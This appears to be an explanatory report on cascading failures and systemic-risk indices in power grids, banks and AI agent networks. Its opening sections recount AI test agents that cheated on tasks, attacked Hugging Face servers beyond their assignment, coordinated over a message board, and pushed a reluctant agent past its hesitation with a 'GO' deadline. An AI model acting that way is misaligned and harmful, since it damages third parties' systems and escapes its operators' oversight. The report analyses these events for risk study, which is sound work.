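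Much of this effort came from a false belief the agents shared. They had found a way to produce the correct answers by cheating, but they thought the scoring program would also check how they got them. They had read about this check in a published paper, and messages on the board repeated the claim. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so attacking Hugging Face didn't raise their scores.

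#### What coordination contributed

Agents divided the work and reused each other's findings. One agent with a large budget sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that came from it, sometimes through other agents. Some agents also ran experiments that would probably ruin their own task but give the others information.

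Wijk and colleagues believe that a single agent of similar ability could not have achieved some of the results, even with a long run, but nobody ran the same tests without a message board for comparison. Coordination also had drawbacks. Agents duplicated work, overwrote each other's files and ignored requests to wait. One allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan and then went ahead.

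Messages could also overcome an agent's reluctance. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent held back because Hugging Face was outside its task. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued. Other agents refused to take part, and some argued against particular tactics. But more than 90% of the agents active on the board during the surge joined the attack, so the refusals did little to contain it.

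#### How it ended

Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended their runs, but they don't know which. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July and then began stopping the tests. It says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it had not applied such monitoring to these tests.

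OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board as a side effect of repairs in early July. This gave only brief protection, because agents set up the new board about a day after the tests resumed.

According to a technical report from OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories and reached limited internal data. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products.

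The evidence is unusually detailed, with about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning. But the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they found that it made errors. OpenAI could also redact information from the investigators' published findings.

### The outages of November 2026

Microsoft's email, US air traffic and payments at JPMorgan Chase all suffered major disruptions between 12 and 16 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that Markwayne Mullin, the US Homeland Security Secretary, passed on an unnamed contact's theory that superintelligence could be responsible. Mullin described the incidents as unrelated. Protos' *LIVE* (2026) reports that a Republican senator said that if this was a coincidence, it was the greatest in history.

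Microsoft's preliminary findings describe a cascade within its own network. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* lists three factors:

- a software defect dating from July in the gateway servers, which direct users' requests
- extra traffic after a routine rerouting of Microsoft Teams
- an unrelated problem that had already taken about 14% of server capacity out of use.

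If a system loses 14% of its capacity, each remaining server has about 16% more traffic to handle. During the outage, Microsoft's systems redirected traffic from unresponsive servers to the others, until more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. If all the traffic had still been arriving, each working server would have faced at least five times its normal load. Full recovery took more than 24 hours. Microsoft ruled out AI agents as a cause, although the outage disrupted its AI assistant, Copilot.

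The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs its air traffic control, stopped departures nationwide on 13 November. The stop came after old communications equipment became unstable under about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Investigators traced the traffic to two possible sites, one of which had just received a new router, and the network stabilised after the FAA blocked both. The FAA's head said there was no evidence that AI was involved. UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* reports that about 3,500 aircraft were in the air and all landed safely. Airlines cancelled around 12,500 flights that day, though not all because of the stop.

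JPMorgan Chase attributed its delayed transactions on 16 November to a software bug, according to PYMNTS's *Chase, Microsoft and FAA Meltdowns Hand AI Its Big Moment*. Customers of other banks also reported problems, but these reports can't show whether the failure spread, because a customer whose payment to a Chase account is delayed may blame their own bank.

These explanations could change. On 14 November, the FAA was still looking for the defective equipment, and Microsoft called its findings preliminary. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (20 November 2026) gives similar technical causes and suggests that the failures may not have happened "at once".

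A cluster like this could plausibly occur by chance. Suppose 24 outages of national importance occur in a year, independently and on random days. The chance of at least three in any particular six-day period is under 1%, but a year contains about 60 non-overlapping periods of that length, and the chance that at least one has three or more outages is about 37%. People also notice more failures when they are looking for a pattern. After the first few outages, Protos added an hour-long fault on the National Weather Service's website to its list.

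### Which propagation rules fit

Microsoft's outage was a cascade, although nothing indicates that it spread to the FAA or JPMorgan Chase. The simple rules describe parts of the outage and of the four earlier incidents.

| Incident | Closest rule | What the rule leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Stock-market crash | Branching process, in which sales lead to more sales | Traders can withdraw, which removes buyers |
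| AWS | Dependency, then overload | Recovery adds load of its own |
| Waymo | Common shock, then overload of a shared queue | Stalled cars worsen the traffic around them |
| Hugging Face | Contact, at least at first | One message can reach every agent on the board |
| Microsoft | Overload | A hidden defect appears only under certain traffic |

Either of two rules could explain the surge on 11 July. Under a contact rule, one message persuaded nearly all of the hundreds of agents it reached. Under a threshold rule, agents joined because enough others already had. Both rules would produce the same jump because all the agents were reading the same board. Telling them apart would require agents that saw the message but not how many others had joined, or that saw how many had joined but not the message.

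None of these rules accounts for couplings that appear or become important during the incident. Before the tests, a map of OpenAI's agents would have shown no links between them. A map of Waymo's cars might have included the confirmation queue, but that link would not have looked dangerous until demand exceeded what staff could handle.

The rules also leave out parts that spread damage while following their instructions, as cars with cruise control can. Monitoring that counted only broken components would have missed the selling program, which matched its sales to trading volume; AWS's load balancers, which removed servers that had failed a test; and Waymo's cars, which waited for confirmation.

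In the simple models, a cascade usually stops when nothing else can fail. In these cases, the exchange halted trading, engineers limited incoming work, Waymo withdrew its cars and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents. The damage depended partly on how soon a person or an automatic safeguard intervened. A model that leaves out intervention could match the final size of one of these cascades but predict the next one incorrectly.

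### Forecasts of larger cascades

Dario Amodei, who heads OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, wrote in a September 2026 essay quoted by IBTimes UK that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. One of the investigators of the July incident calls it "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence and says it might be the last such warning.

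Cybersecurity experts have questioned the botnet scenario because the internet consists of many different systems and such a swarm would need enormous resources. The July agents ran on computers that OpenAI supplied, and the attack faded once most of them stopped. A botnet would have to find its own computing power, and most hijacked devices are far too weak to run a large language model.

OpenAI calls the July incident an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very persistent agents and messages that drew the agents away from their goals. The company had turned off safeguards that it uses in its products. In later tests, the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses could reduce agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold.

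That reduction offers little protection against someone who deliberately builds a hostile swarm without the safeguards. OpenAI expects attackers to try this. They could cause great damage without controlling the whole internet, because a few widely used providers support much of banking, aviation and business communication.

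## Indices computed from a model of the cascade

The incidents in the previous section have each happened too rarely for anyone to estimate their probabilities by counting. Analysts can instead calculate a cascade risk index from a model that makes assumptions about how failures start, how they spread and how much damage they do. The star of one coordinating agent and three workers is small enough to show how much each assumption affects the index.

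### Building an index for the star

The modeller first defines what counts as a failure. An agent could stop, miss a deadline or pass on a wrong result, and each kind of failure may spread with a different probability.

The next step is to list the nodes. If all four agents run on one language model and that model isn't on the list, the calculation leaves out its outages, however common they are. A file that all the workers edit also needs to be a node, or to be represented by links between the workers.

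The coupling matrix then records how strongly each node affects every other node. In the star, each link passes a failure on with probability 0.3, but in practice someone has to estimate that figure. Suppose a failure could have crossed a link on 50 occasions and did so on 15. A rough 95% range for the true probability is 0.17 to 0.43. If the coordinator fails first, the mean cascade size is then between 1.5 and 2.3 nodes, but the chance of losing all four ranges from 0.5% to 8%. Errors in the matrix affect the chance of a rare outcome much more than they affect the average, because a rare outcome requires several links to pass the failure on.

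Trigger probabilities describe how often each node fails first. Suppose the coordinator fails first in 1% of months and each worker in 2%, with at most one trigger a month. An index can also leave out trigger probabilities and start from a failure that has already happened, as the index for robot teams does.

The propagation rule determines how failures spread after the trigger. This example uses the contact rule. Another rule can give very different outcomes on the same links, as the earlier threshold calculation showed.

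With these inputs, the expected cascade size is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9 if the coordinator fails first, and 1 + 0.3 × (1 + 2 × 0.3) = 1.48 if a worker fails first.

The modeller then attaches a loss to each outcome. In the earlier example, each failed node cost $1,000, except that losing all four cost $1 million. The final step reduces the whole distribution of losses to one number, and there are many ways to do this:

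| Summary | Coordinator fails first | A worker fails first |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cascade size | 1.9 | 1.48 |
| Expected failures after the trigger | 0.9 | 0.48 |
| Chance that at least two nodes fail | 65.7% | 30.0% |
| Chance that all four nodes fail | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Mean size in the worst 5% of cascades | 3.54 | 3.54 |
| Average loss | $28,792 | $28,372 |

The coordinator looks almost twice as dangerous as a worker if you don't count the triggering failure, but the two are nearly equal by average loss, most of which comes from the rare total failure.

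An operator who mainly wants fewer repairs should therefore protect the coordinator first. An operator who is concerned only about total failure gains equally from making any one link safer, because halving any link's probability halves the chance of losing all four nodes, wherever the cascade starts.

Accounting for trigger probabilities can reverse the ranking of the nodes. With the monthly figures above, cascades that start at the coordinator cause an average of 0.019 failures a month, and those that start at each worker cause 0.030. By this measure, a worker is more dangerous than the coordinator if it is more than about 1.3 times as likely to fail first. Over all four nodes, the expected total is 0.11 failures a month, with the whole team failing about once in 44 years.

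Larger networks have too many possible outcomes to list, so analysts simulate them. A thousand simulated cascades would estimate the star's 2.7% with a standard error of about half a percentage point. The same number of runs would have a 90% chance of missing a one-in-10,000 outcome, so an index of rare disasters needs far more simulations than an index of average size.

### Expected load shed in a power grid

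Nazari and Varmazyari (2026), in *Cascading Contingency Analysis of Modern Power Systems*, use the average as their summary. Their Cascading Risk Index is

CRI = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*L*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the grid reaches state *i*, which is a particular set of failed components. *L*ᵢ is the load shed in that state, meaning the customer demand, in megawatts, that the grid no longer serves.

The probabilities come from a chain of calculations that starts with one outage. A simplified model, known as DC power flow, gives the new flow on each remaining line. Only lines above their rated limit can fail next. Each of these gets a weight of

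1 / (1 + e^(−*x*/Δ))

where *x* is the flow above the limit and Δ sets how sharply the weight rises with the overload. Nazari and Varmazyari divide each weight by the sum of the weights to get the probability that this line fails next. One line fails at each step, and the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The cascade ends when no line is overloaded or the grid splits into separate parts.

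Nazari and Varmazyari set Δ to 0.05. If two lines exceed their limits by 0.05 and 0.15 in the same units, their weights are 0.73 and 0.95, so the first has a 43% chance of failing next and the second has a 57% chance. A utility with good records could estimate Δ from past overloads and the outages that followed them.

In this method, every overloaded line has a weight between 0.5 and 1, so a line far above its limit is at most twice as likely to fail next as one barely above it. Because the weights are divided by their sum, an overload always leads to an outage. If only one line is overloaded, it fails with certainty, even if its weight is 0.73. The calculation therefore leaves out the possibility that an operator relieves the line in time.

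The amount of load shed also depends on chosen settings. If demand exceeds the available generation, the model reduces all demand by the same proportion. It cuts demand further when the most heavily loaded line is above 95% of its limit. When that line is at 120%, the extra cut is 6.8% of the demand still served. If the grid splits, only the part with the main balancing generator keeps its power, which may overstate the loss when other parts have their own generators.

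In their results, Nazari and Varmazyari use an accumulated version of the index, which counts the states a cascade passes through as well as the one where it ends. Suppose one cascade leaves 100 MW unserved, then 200 and finally 300, while another loses 300 MW in a single step. Adding each state's load shed in full gives totals of 600 and 300 MW, although both cascades end with the same loss. This version penalises long cascades, but it no longer gives the expected number of megawatts lost.

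The index leaves out how often each initial outage happens. An outage that causes a mild cascade every year could do more harm over time than one that causes a severe cascade once a century, yet have a lower index. Nazari and Varmazyari also note that the index is an average and suggest Average Value-at-Risk as future work. As the star shows, switching from the mean to the tail can entirely remove a difference between two triggers.

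They tested the method only by simulation, on a standard test grid with 39 connection points, 10 generators and 46 lines. They cite the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, in which oscillations and rapid disconnections removed 15 GW of generation, as one reason better tools are needed. Their model doesn't simulate oscillations or voltage collapse, so a low index would give little assurance against such a blackout.

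### The area under a survival curve

Korkali and colleagues needed a single number for a whole network so they could compare the Polish grid with other layouts. They made a share *f* of the nodes, chosen at random, fail and simulated the cascade. They counted the network as surviving if its largest connected group still contained more than half of all nodes. They then plotted the share of runs in which the network survived against *f*.

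Their vulnerability index is minus the logarithm of the area under this survival curve:

−log ∫₀¹ *P*(*f*) d*f*

where *P*(*f*) is the probability of survival after a trigger of size *f*. A fragile network has a small area and therefore a high index.

The star survives if at least three of its four nodes remain connected. If no node fails at the start, survival is certain. If one random node fails, the network survives only if that node is a worker (75%) and the failure doesn't spread to the coordinator (70%), which gives a survival probability of 52.5%. If two or more nodes fail at the start, survival is impossible. The area under straight lines joining these points is 0.256, which gives an index of 1.36 using natural logarithms. The index would be 1.16 if failures couldn't spread, so most of the 1.36 comes from the star's size and shape rather than the cascade.

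A connected group can't include nodes the network has lost, so the area is never above 0.5 and the index is never below 0.69. Each increase of 0.69 in the index means the area has halved.

This area weights all trigger sizes equally, although small triggers are usually much more common than large ones. Suppose one network survives every trigger that removes less than 20% of its nodes and no larger one. Another has a 40% chance of surviving any trigger that removes up to half its nodes, and never survives a larger one. Both areas are 0.2, so both indices are 1.61. An operator who usually loses only a few nodes at a time would be far safer with the first network.

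The triggers are also random, so the index is of little use for assessing deliberate attacks. In the star, an attacker can break up the network every time by disabling the coordinator, but only a quarter of random triggers break it up. Because the index covers the whole network, it also can't show that the coordinator is the weak point.

Korkali and colleagues counted how often more than half the network survived, instead of averaging cascade sizes, because the power-flow approximation becomes particularly inaccurate in very large cascades. An average would include many unreliable values, and the count depends less on them. They also checked average sizes and reached much the same conclusions.

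### Distance from the threshold

A threshold index measures how far a system is from the point at which small disturbances start to grow, without simulating the cascade. Its simplest form is 1 − *m*, where *m* is the reproduction number. For a network, the corresponding growth measure takes the place of *m*.

In a branching process where each failure directly causes an average of n further failures, with n below 1, the mean cascade size is 1/(1 − n). A fall in 1 − n from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the mean from 2 failures to 2.5, while a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 raises it from 5 to 10.

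For the star, the transmission probability times the spectral radius is 0.52, which is 0.48 below the threshold of 1. This distance is a single number for all four nodes, so it can't rank the coordinator above a worker. It also doesn't depend on how much damage failures do or how often they start.

This distance can rank a more dangerous network as safer. The earlier chain of ten programs has a spectral radius of 0 and so gets the best possible score of 1, but an error at its start brings down 6.5 programs on average, compared with 1.9 nodes when the star's coordinator fails. A threshold index is most useful for tracking one system whose structure stays the same while its load or coupling changes.

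### Clearing debts between banks

An index for banks can start instead from their balance sheets, which record how much each bank stands to lose if another fails. The standard model, from *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (Eisenberg and Noe, 2001), calculates what each firm can pay when its income depends on payments from the others.

Let *o*ᵢ be the total that firm *i* owes, *x*ᵢ its resources from outside the network, and *s*ⱼᵢ the share of firm *j*'s debts that it owes to firm *i*. The payment *p*ᵢ that firm *i* makes is

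*p*ᵢ = min(*o*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ + Σⱼ *s*ⱼᵢ*p*ⱼ)

A firm pays its debts in full if it can. Otherwise it divides everything it has among its creditors in proportion to what it owes them. Its shareholders receive nothing until it has paid its debts, but they don't have to make up a shortfall.

The formula is circular, since each payment depends on the others. Eisenberg and Noe proved that a consistent set of payments always exists and is unique under mild conditions. Their algorithm starts with every firm paying in full, then identifies the firms that can't and recalculates the payments. As *A Dynamic Default Contagion Model* (2019) explains, this takes at most as many rounds as there are firms.

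Suppose bank A owes bank B $50 million, and banks B and C each owe the other $50 million. Their outside assets are worth $20 million at A, $50 million at B and $100 million at C, and they have no other debts. If A could pay in full, B and C would each have capital, meaning assets minus debts, of $100 million.

In the first round, A has only $20 million to pay its $50 million debt. In the second, B receives $20 million from A and $50 million from C, which together with its outside assets gives it $120 million. That easily covers B's own debt, so no other bank defaults. B has lost $30 million and C has lost nothing. If A paid nothing, B would lose $50 million and C would still lose nothing.

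The basic model assumes that default costs nothing. Every dollar that leaves one bank arrives at another, so the network affects who bears a loss but can't increase the total. Later versions drop this assumption. According to *Clearing Sections of Lattice Liability Networks* (2025), Rogers and Veraart added bankruptcy costs, which reduce what creditors recover. If such costs consumed half of A's remaining assets, B would receive only $10 million.

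Central banks and regulators have built models of this kind into their stress tests. An analyst can turn the payments into a risk index by varying the outside assets at random, calculating the payments in each case and summarising the shortfalls. *Systemic values-at-risk and their sample-average approximations* (2024) uses a form of Value-at-Risk for the last step.

### DebtRank and partial distress

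In the clearing example, C lost nothing because B could still pay. But if A pays nothing, B loses half its capital, and anyone who wanted to buy C's loan to B might offer less for it. In *DebtRank*, Battiston, Puliga and colleagues (2012) created an index that includes this kind of loss. They argued that models miss the distress that builds up before a default if only defaults affect other banks.

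DebtRank gives each bank a distress level *h* from 0 to 1, where 1 means default. The impact of bank *i* on bank *j* is

*W*ᵢⱼ = min(1, *A*ⱼᵢ / *E*ⱼ)

where *A*ⱼᵢ is the amount that *j* has lent to *i*, and *E*ⱼ is *j*'s capital. If *j* would lose all its capital when *i* defaults, the impact is 1.

The impacts of one bank on its lenders can add up to more than 1. In an example by Battiston and colleagues, three banks lent $10, $5 and $15 to the same borrower. These loans were between a fifth and a third of each bank's investments, but 50%, 40% and 60% of its capital, for a total impact of 1.5. When lenders have little capital relative to their assets, their losses as shares of capital can therefore add up to more than the borrower's own.

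At each step, the distress of bank *j* becomes

*h*ⱼ(*t*) = min[1, *h*ⱼ(*t* − 1) + Σᵢ *W*ᵢⱼ*h*ᵢ(*t* − 1)]

The sum covers only banks that became distressed in the previous step. Each bank passes on its distress once and then becomes inactive. It can still receive distress from others, but it doesn't pass on the extra amount.

Battiston and colleagues introduced this one-pass rule because networks can contain loops. If B's distress reaches C, returns to B and goes round again, a simple sum over all routes can count the same impact more than once and exceed 1. The rule prevents this by letting distress cross each loan at most once. Deleting every loop would also prevent it, but would remove many real loans from the network.

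#### Three banks by hand

The three banks in the clearing example have the impacts DebtRank needs. B lent $50 million to A and has capital of $100 million, so A's impact on B is 0.5. B and C also have an impact of 0.5 on each other. If A defaults and pays nothing, distress spreads as follows:

| Step | A | B | C | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | A defaults |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | A affects B |
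| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | B affects C |
| 4 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.25 | C affects B |

The process stops there, because B has already passed on its distress once.

The final index weights each bank by its economic value *v*, for which Battiston and colleagues use its share of all lending in the network. It leaves out the initial distress, as in the formula that *DebtRank-transparency* (2013) gives:

*R* = Σⱼ *h*ⱼ(*T*)*v*ⱼ − Σⱼ *h*ⱼ(1)*v*ⱼ

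where *T* is the last step. B made $100 million of the $150 million in loans, C made $50 million and A made none. A's DebtRank is therefore 0.625 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 1/3, or 0.5.

A's default therefore affects $75 million of lending, half the economic value in the network. B and C together lose $87.5 million of capital ($62.5 million plus $25 million). A regulator who reads the index as a loss in dollars needs to check which value it is a share of.

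#### The Federal Reserve's borrowers

Battiston and colleagues applied DebtRank to 22 institutions that had borrowed heavily from the US Federal Reserve during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2010. The average DebtRank rose from 0.08 early in the crisis to 0.52 at its peak. At that point, many institutions could each affect more than 70% of the value in the network, although each held less than 10% of the network's total assets. The correlation between DebtRank and asset size was always below 0.4, so ranking by size would have given a different list of dangerous institutions.

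The loans between these institutions were confidential, so Battiston and colleagues used the institutions' shareholdings in each other as a stand-in. They initially scaled the largest impact on each bank to 0.2, a value taken from data on Brazilian banks. They then raised the impacts as the banks' stock-market values fell, so much of the rise in DebtRank comes directly from falling share prices. Battiston and colleagues advise caution because the real network is unknown.

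#### Passing on every loss

In *DebtRank*, Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues (2015) showed that the one-pass rule can seriously underestimate losses. A bank that has passed on a small shock may later receive a much larger one through a loop, but the rule prevents it from passing on the second shock.

Their correction starts from the balance sheet. They assume that when a borrower loses some percentage of its capital, its lenders reduce the value of their loans to it by the same percentage. The relative loss of bank *i* then follows

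*h*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = min{1, *h*ᵢ(*t*) + Σⱼ Λᵢⱼ[*h*ⱼ(*t*) − *h*ⱼ(*t* − 1)]}

where Λᵢⱼ is the amount that *i* lent to *j*, divided by *i*'s initial capital. Each entry plays the same role as an impact in the original method, but it can be larger than 1, and the matrix lists the lender first.

The bracket contains only the new part of each borrower's loss, which prevents double counting without stopping the process after one pass. If banks passed on their whole accumulated loss at every step, the same loss would be added repeatedly.

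For the three banks, the extra 0.125 that reaches B in step 4 now moves on to C as 0.0625, returns to B as 0.031, and so on. B's final loss is 0.5 plus half of C's, and C's is half of B's, so B loses two thirds of its capital and C loses one third.

| Model, if A pays nothing | B's loss | C's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenberg–Noe clearing | $50.0 million | $0 | $50.0 million |
| Original DebtRank | $62.5 million | $25.0 million | $87.5 million |
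| Corrected DebtRank | $66.7 million | $33.3 million | $100.0 million |

Everything above $50 million comes from banks valuing their loans lower, not from missed payments. B still has more than enough to repay C. C's loss disappears if C holds the loan until B repays it, but the loss has real effects if C has to sell the loan or if falling capital forces it to cut its own lending. The choice between clearing and DebtRank therefore depends on whether lenders are likely to act on the lower values before their borrowers repay.

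The original and corrected versions give the same loss for any bank that a shock can reach by only one route. For other banks, the original gives a lower limit on the loss. In a test on 183 European banks, Bardoscia and colleagues reduced the value of every bank's assets outside the network by 0.5% or 1%. The corrected version gave total losses 1.3 times as large as the original did in 2008, and 1.7 times as large in 2013. With the 0.5% shock, contagion multiplied the direct loss by about three in normal periods and six during the crisis.

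The data included only each bank's total lending to and borrowing from other banks, so these calculations used 100 plausible networks generated from those totals. Shocks were also applied to one bank at a time. The banks that caused the largest losses elsewhere were also the most vulnerable to shocks at other banks, so the risk was concentrated in a few institutions.

#### When losses grow

The corrected version also provides a threshold index, the spectral radius of Λ. Losses shrink from round to round if it is below 1, and for the three banks it is 0.5. If B and C each lent the other $110 million, with the same capital of $100 million, it would be 1.1. A loss of 1% at B would then cause a loss of 1.1% at C, which would cause a further loss of 1.21% at B, and the losses would keep growing until one of them defaulted.

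Sources differ on how far such a process goes. *Systemic risk measured by systems resiliency to initial shocks* (2023) keeps the matrix constant after banks fail and states that the initial shock consumes the whole system when the spectral radius is 1 or more. Bardoscia and colleagues remove each failed bank from the matrix, which can bring the spectral radius below 1, so they conclude only that at least one bank defaults. This difference matters more than the threshold to an operator who wants to know how much of the system would survive.

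#### How much distress to pass on

*What is the Minimal Systemic Risk in Financial Exposure Networks?* (2019) still uses the original calculation rather than the corrected one, because the original is more widely used and because endless cycling of shocks may be undesirable. In practice, the corrected calculation stops once the shocks are smaller than a chosen cut-off.

The proportional rule is a larger source of doubt. A bank that has lost 10% of its capital may be almost as likely to repay its debts as before, so cutting the value of loans to it by 10% may be too much. A default-only model would make no cut. *Understanding Financial Contagion* (2025) describes a later, non-linear version of DebtRank between these two, in which small losses pass on little distress and larger ones pass on more. To choose among the three, an analyst would need data on how lenders revalue loans to weakened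 banks.

DebtRank can be used outside finance wherever damage can be partial. In the star, the 0.3 on each link then becomes the share of an agent's lost output that a neighbour also loses, instead of a probability. If the coordinator fails completely, the workers lose 0.9 of an agent's output in total, which matches the expected number of further failures under the contact rule. If a worker fails completely, the other three nodes lose a total of 0.53 of an agent's output with the original DebtRank and 0.59 with the corrected one, compared with 0.48 expected further failures under the contact rule. Both DebtRank figures are higher because damage to the other workers weakens the coordinator further, which can't happen under the contact rule.

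### What each index needs and what it hides

| Index | What it measures | Unit | Data it needs | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cascade size | Average number of nodes that fail after a given trigger | Nodes | Transmission probability of each link | Rare total failures |
| Chance of total failure | How often a trigger brings down every node | Probability | Precise transmission probabilities | All smaller cascades |
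| Cascading Risk Index | Average demand lost after a given outage | Megawatts, or share of total demand | Grid model, line limits and the link between overload and outage | Worst cases, frequency of the initial outage and overloads that operators relieve |
| Vulnerability index of Korkali and colleagues | How well a network survives random triggers of every size | None (a logarithm) | Network model and many simulated triggers | Dangerous nodes, deliberate attacks and how likely each trigger size is |
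| Distance from the threshold | Whether small disturbances shrink or grow, and how quickly | None | Failure counts by stage, or a coupling matrix | Costs, starting points and, if it uses the spectral radius, damage in one-way chains |
| Shortfall in Eisenberg–Noe clearing | Debts that firms can't pay | Money | Every debt and all outside assets | Falls in the value of loans before anyone misses a payment |
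| Original DebtRank | Economic value that one bank's distress affects | Share of total value | Loans between banks, capital and a weight for each bank | Losses that go round a loop again, and loans that borrowers later repay in full |
| Corrected DebtRank | Capital lost after all rounds of distress | Share of capital | Loans between banks and capital | Whether lenders really reduce loan values in proportion |

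## Indices computed from market data and weighted indicators

The indices in the previous section need a map of the links or enough data to simulate the spread, and often neither exists. A bank supervisor may not know who has lent to whom, and a company may not know which of its agents read each other's output. Analysts can instead infer dependence from prices that move together, or add up scores for features that should make a failure more damaging, such as a bank's size or an agent's permissions.

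### CoVaR

Adrian and Brunnermeier (2016), in *CoVaR*, infer dependence from market data. CoVaR is the Value-at-Risk of the whole financial system, given that one firm is in a particular state. The index compares two such states:

ΔCoVaR = CoVaR with the firm in distress − CoVaR with the firm in its median state

A firm counts as in distress when its loss equals its Value-at-Risk. With weekly data and a 5% probability, this is the loss the firm exceeds in one week out of 20.

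Counting weeks directly would leave very little data. Out of 1,000 weeks, a firm's worst 5% is 50 weeks, and the system's worst 5% of those is only two or three. Adrian and Brunnermeier therefore use quantile regression, which fits a line to all the weeks so that the system's loss lies above the line in only 5% of them.

Suppose this line is 4% plus 0.3 times the firm's loss, the firm's median loss is zero, and its 5% Value-at-Risk is 10%. The system's Value-at-Risk is then 4% when the firm has a typical week and 7% when the firm is in distress, so ΔCoVaR is 3 percentage points.

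The firm may not have caused any of those 3 points. A sudden rise in interest rates could hit the firm and the rest of the system in the same week, and the regression would give the same line. Rescuing the firm would reduce the system's losses only if the firm's distress had been spreading. Adrian and Brunnermeier accept this and describe ΔCoVaR as a measure of tail dependence, which need not be causal.

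If losses follow a normal distribution, ΔCoVaR at the 5% level is 1.645 times the correlation between the firm and the system, times the system's standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 2%, a large bank with a correlation of 0.6 has a ΔCoVaR of 2.0 percentage points. A $10 million fund that exactly copies the financial sector's returns has a correlation of 1 and a ΔCoVaR of 3.3 percentage points, although its failure would harm almost nobody. Adrian and Brunnermeier also give a dollar version, which multiplies the index by the firm's size. This makes the small fund's score small, but it still doesn't show whether a large bank causes losses or suffers them.

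Swapping the firm and the system doesn't reveal which way harm flows either. If the standard deviation of the bank's returns is 5%, the bank's Value-at-Risk rises by 4.9 points when the system is in distress, while the system's rises by 2.0 points when the bank is in distress. Both figures use the same correlation and differ only because the bank's returns vary more, so the gap isn't evidence that harm flows mainly from the system to the bank.

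### SRISK

Brownlees and Engle (2017), in *SRISK*, estimate how much capital a firm would lack in a crisis:

SRISK = *kD* − (1 − *k*)(1 − *L*)*W*

Here *D* is the firm's debt, *W* is the market value of its shares, and *k* is the fraction of its assets it should hold as capital. *L* is the fraction of *W* the firm would be expected to lose in a crisis. Brownlees and Engle set *k* at 8% and define a crisis as a stock market fall of more than 10% within a month. They estimate *L* from daily share prices, using a model that lets volatility and correlation change over time.

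Suppose a bank has debts of $900 billion and shares worth $100 billion. Its assets are worth $1 trillion, and it needs capital equal to 8% of that, or $80 billion, so it has $20 billion to spare. If a crisis halves the value of its shares, its assets fall to $950 billion. It then needs $76 billion of capital but has only $50 billion, so its SRISK is the $26 billion shortfall.

The required capital ratio strongly affects this result. With *k* at 5.5% instead of 8%, the same bank would lack only about $2 billion.

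Brownlees and Engle add up firms' capital shortfalls to get a figure for the whole system. They count any surplus as zero because they assume that one firm's spare capital is unlikely to rescue another in a crisis.

SRISK assumes a crisis and measures how badly it would hurt the firm. Using SRISK to measure the harm the firm does to others requires a further argument. A bank that is short of capital may stop lending or sell assets quickly, and in a crisis its competitors may be too weak to take its place. This argument is plausible, but the formula doesn't include any links between firms through which the damage could spread.

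AI agents have no share prices, but an operator could calculate something like ΔCoVaR from the error rates in their logs, by comparing the fleet's worst days when one agent is failing with its worst days when that agent is working normally. Like ΔCoVaR, this measure would not distinguish failures that spread between agents from failures with a shared cause, such as two agents reading the same faulty data feed.

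### The Basel score for large banks

International rules on extra capital for the largest banks use balance-sheet figures instead of share prices. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervision, rates the banks with a composite score, an index made by scaling several indicators and combining them with chosen weights. The version that the Committee revised in 2018 has 13 indicators in five categories:

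| Category | Weight | What the indicators count |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 20% | Total exposures |
| Interconnectedness | 20% | Lending to and borrowing from other financial institutions, and securities issued |
| Substitutability | 20% | Payments, assets held for clients, underwriting and trading volume |
| Complexity | 20% | Privately traded derivatives, securities held for trading or sale, and assets that are hard to value |
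| Cross-border activity | 20% | Foreign claims and liabilities |

For each indicator, the Committee divides a bank's amount by the total for a sample of the world's largest banks. The score is the weighted average of these shares, in hundredths of a percentage point. A bank with 2% of the total on every indicator scores 200.

A score of 130 or more makes a bank a "global systemically important bank". It must then hold extra common equity, which is mainly money from shareholders and retained profits:

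| Score | Extra equity, as a share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 530–629 | 3.5% |

The status also brings stricter rules on debt that can absorb losses and on planning for the bank's failure. National supervisors can use their judgement to add a bank that scores below 130.

The Committee caps the substitutability category at 500 points before averaging the five categories, which can lower the extra capital requirement for a bank that could be very hard to replace. Suppose a bank specialises in payments and in holding assets for clients, and has 10% of the total for every substitutability indicator but only 0.5% for every other indicator. It would score 240 without the cap and 140 with it, so the cap lowers its requirement from 1.5% to 1.0%.

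The bands also give banks an incentive to stay just below a boundary. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, moving from 229 to 230 points requires $5 billion of additional equity. A bank can avoid this requirement by shrinking its balance sheet briefly at year-end, and in 2024 the Committee proposed using averages over the year to prevent this practice.

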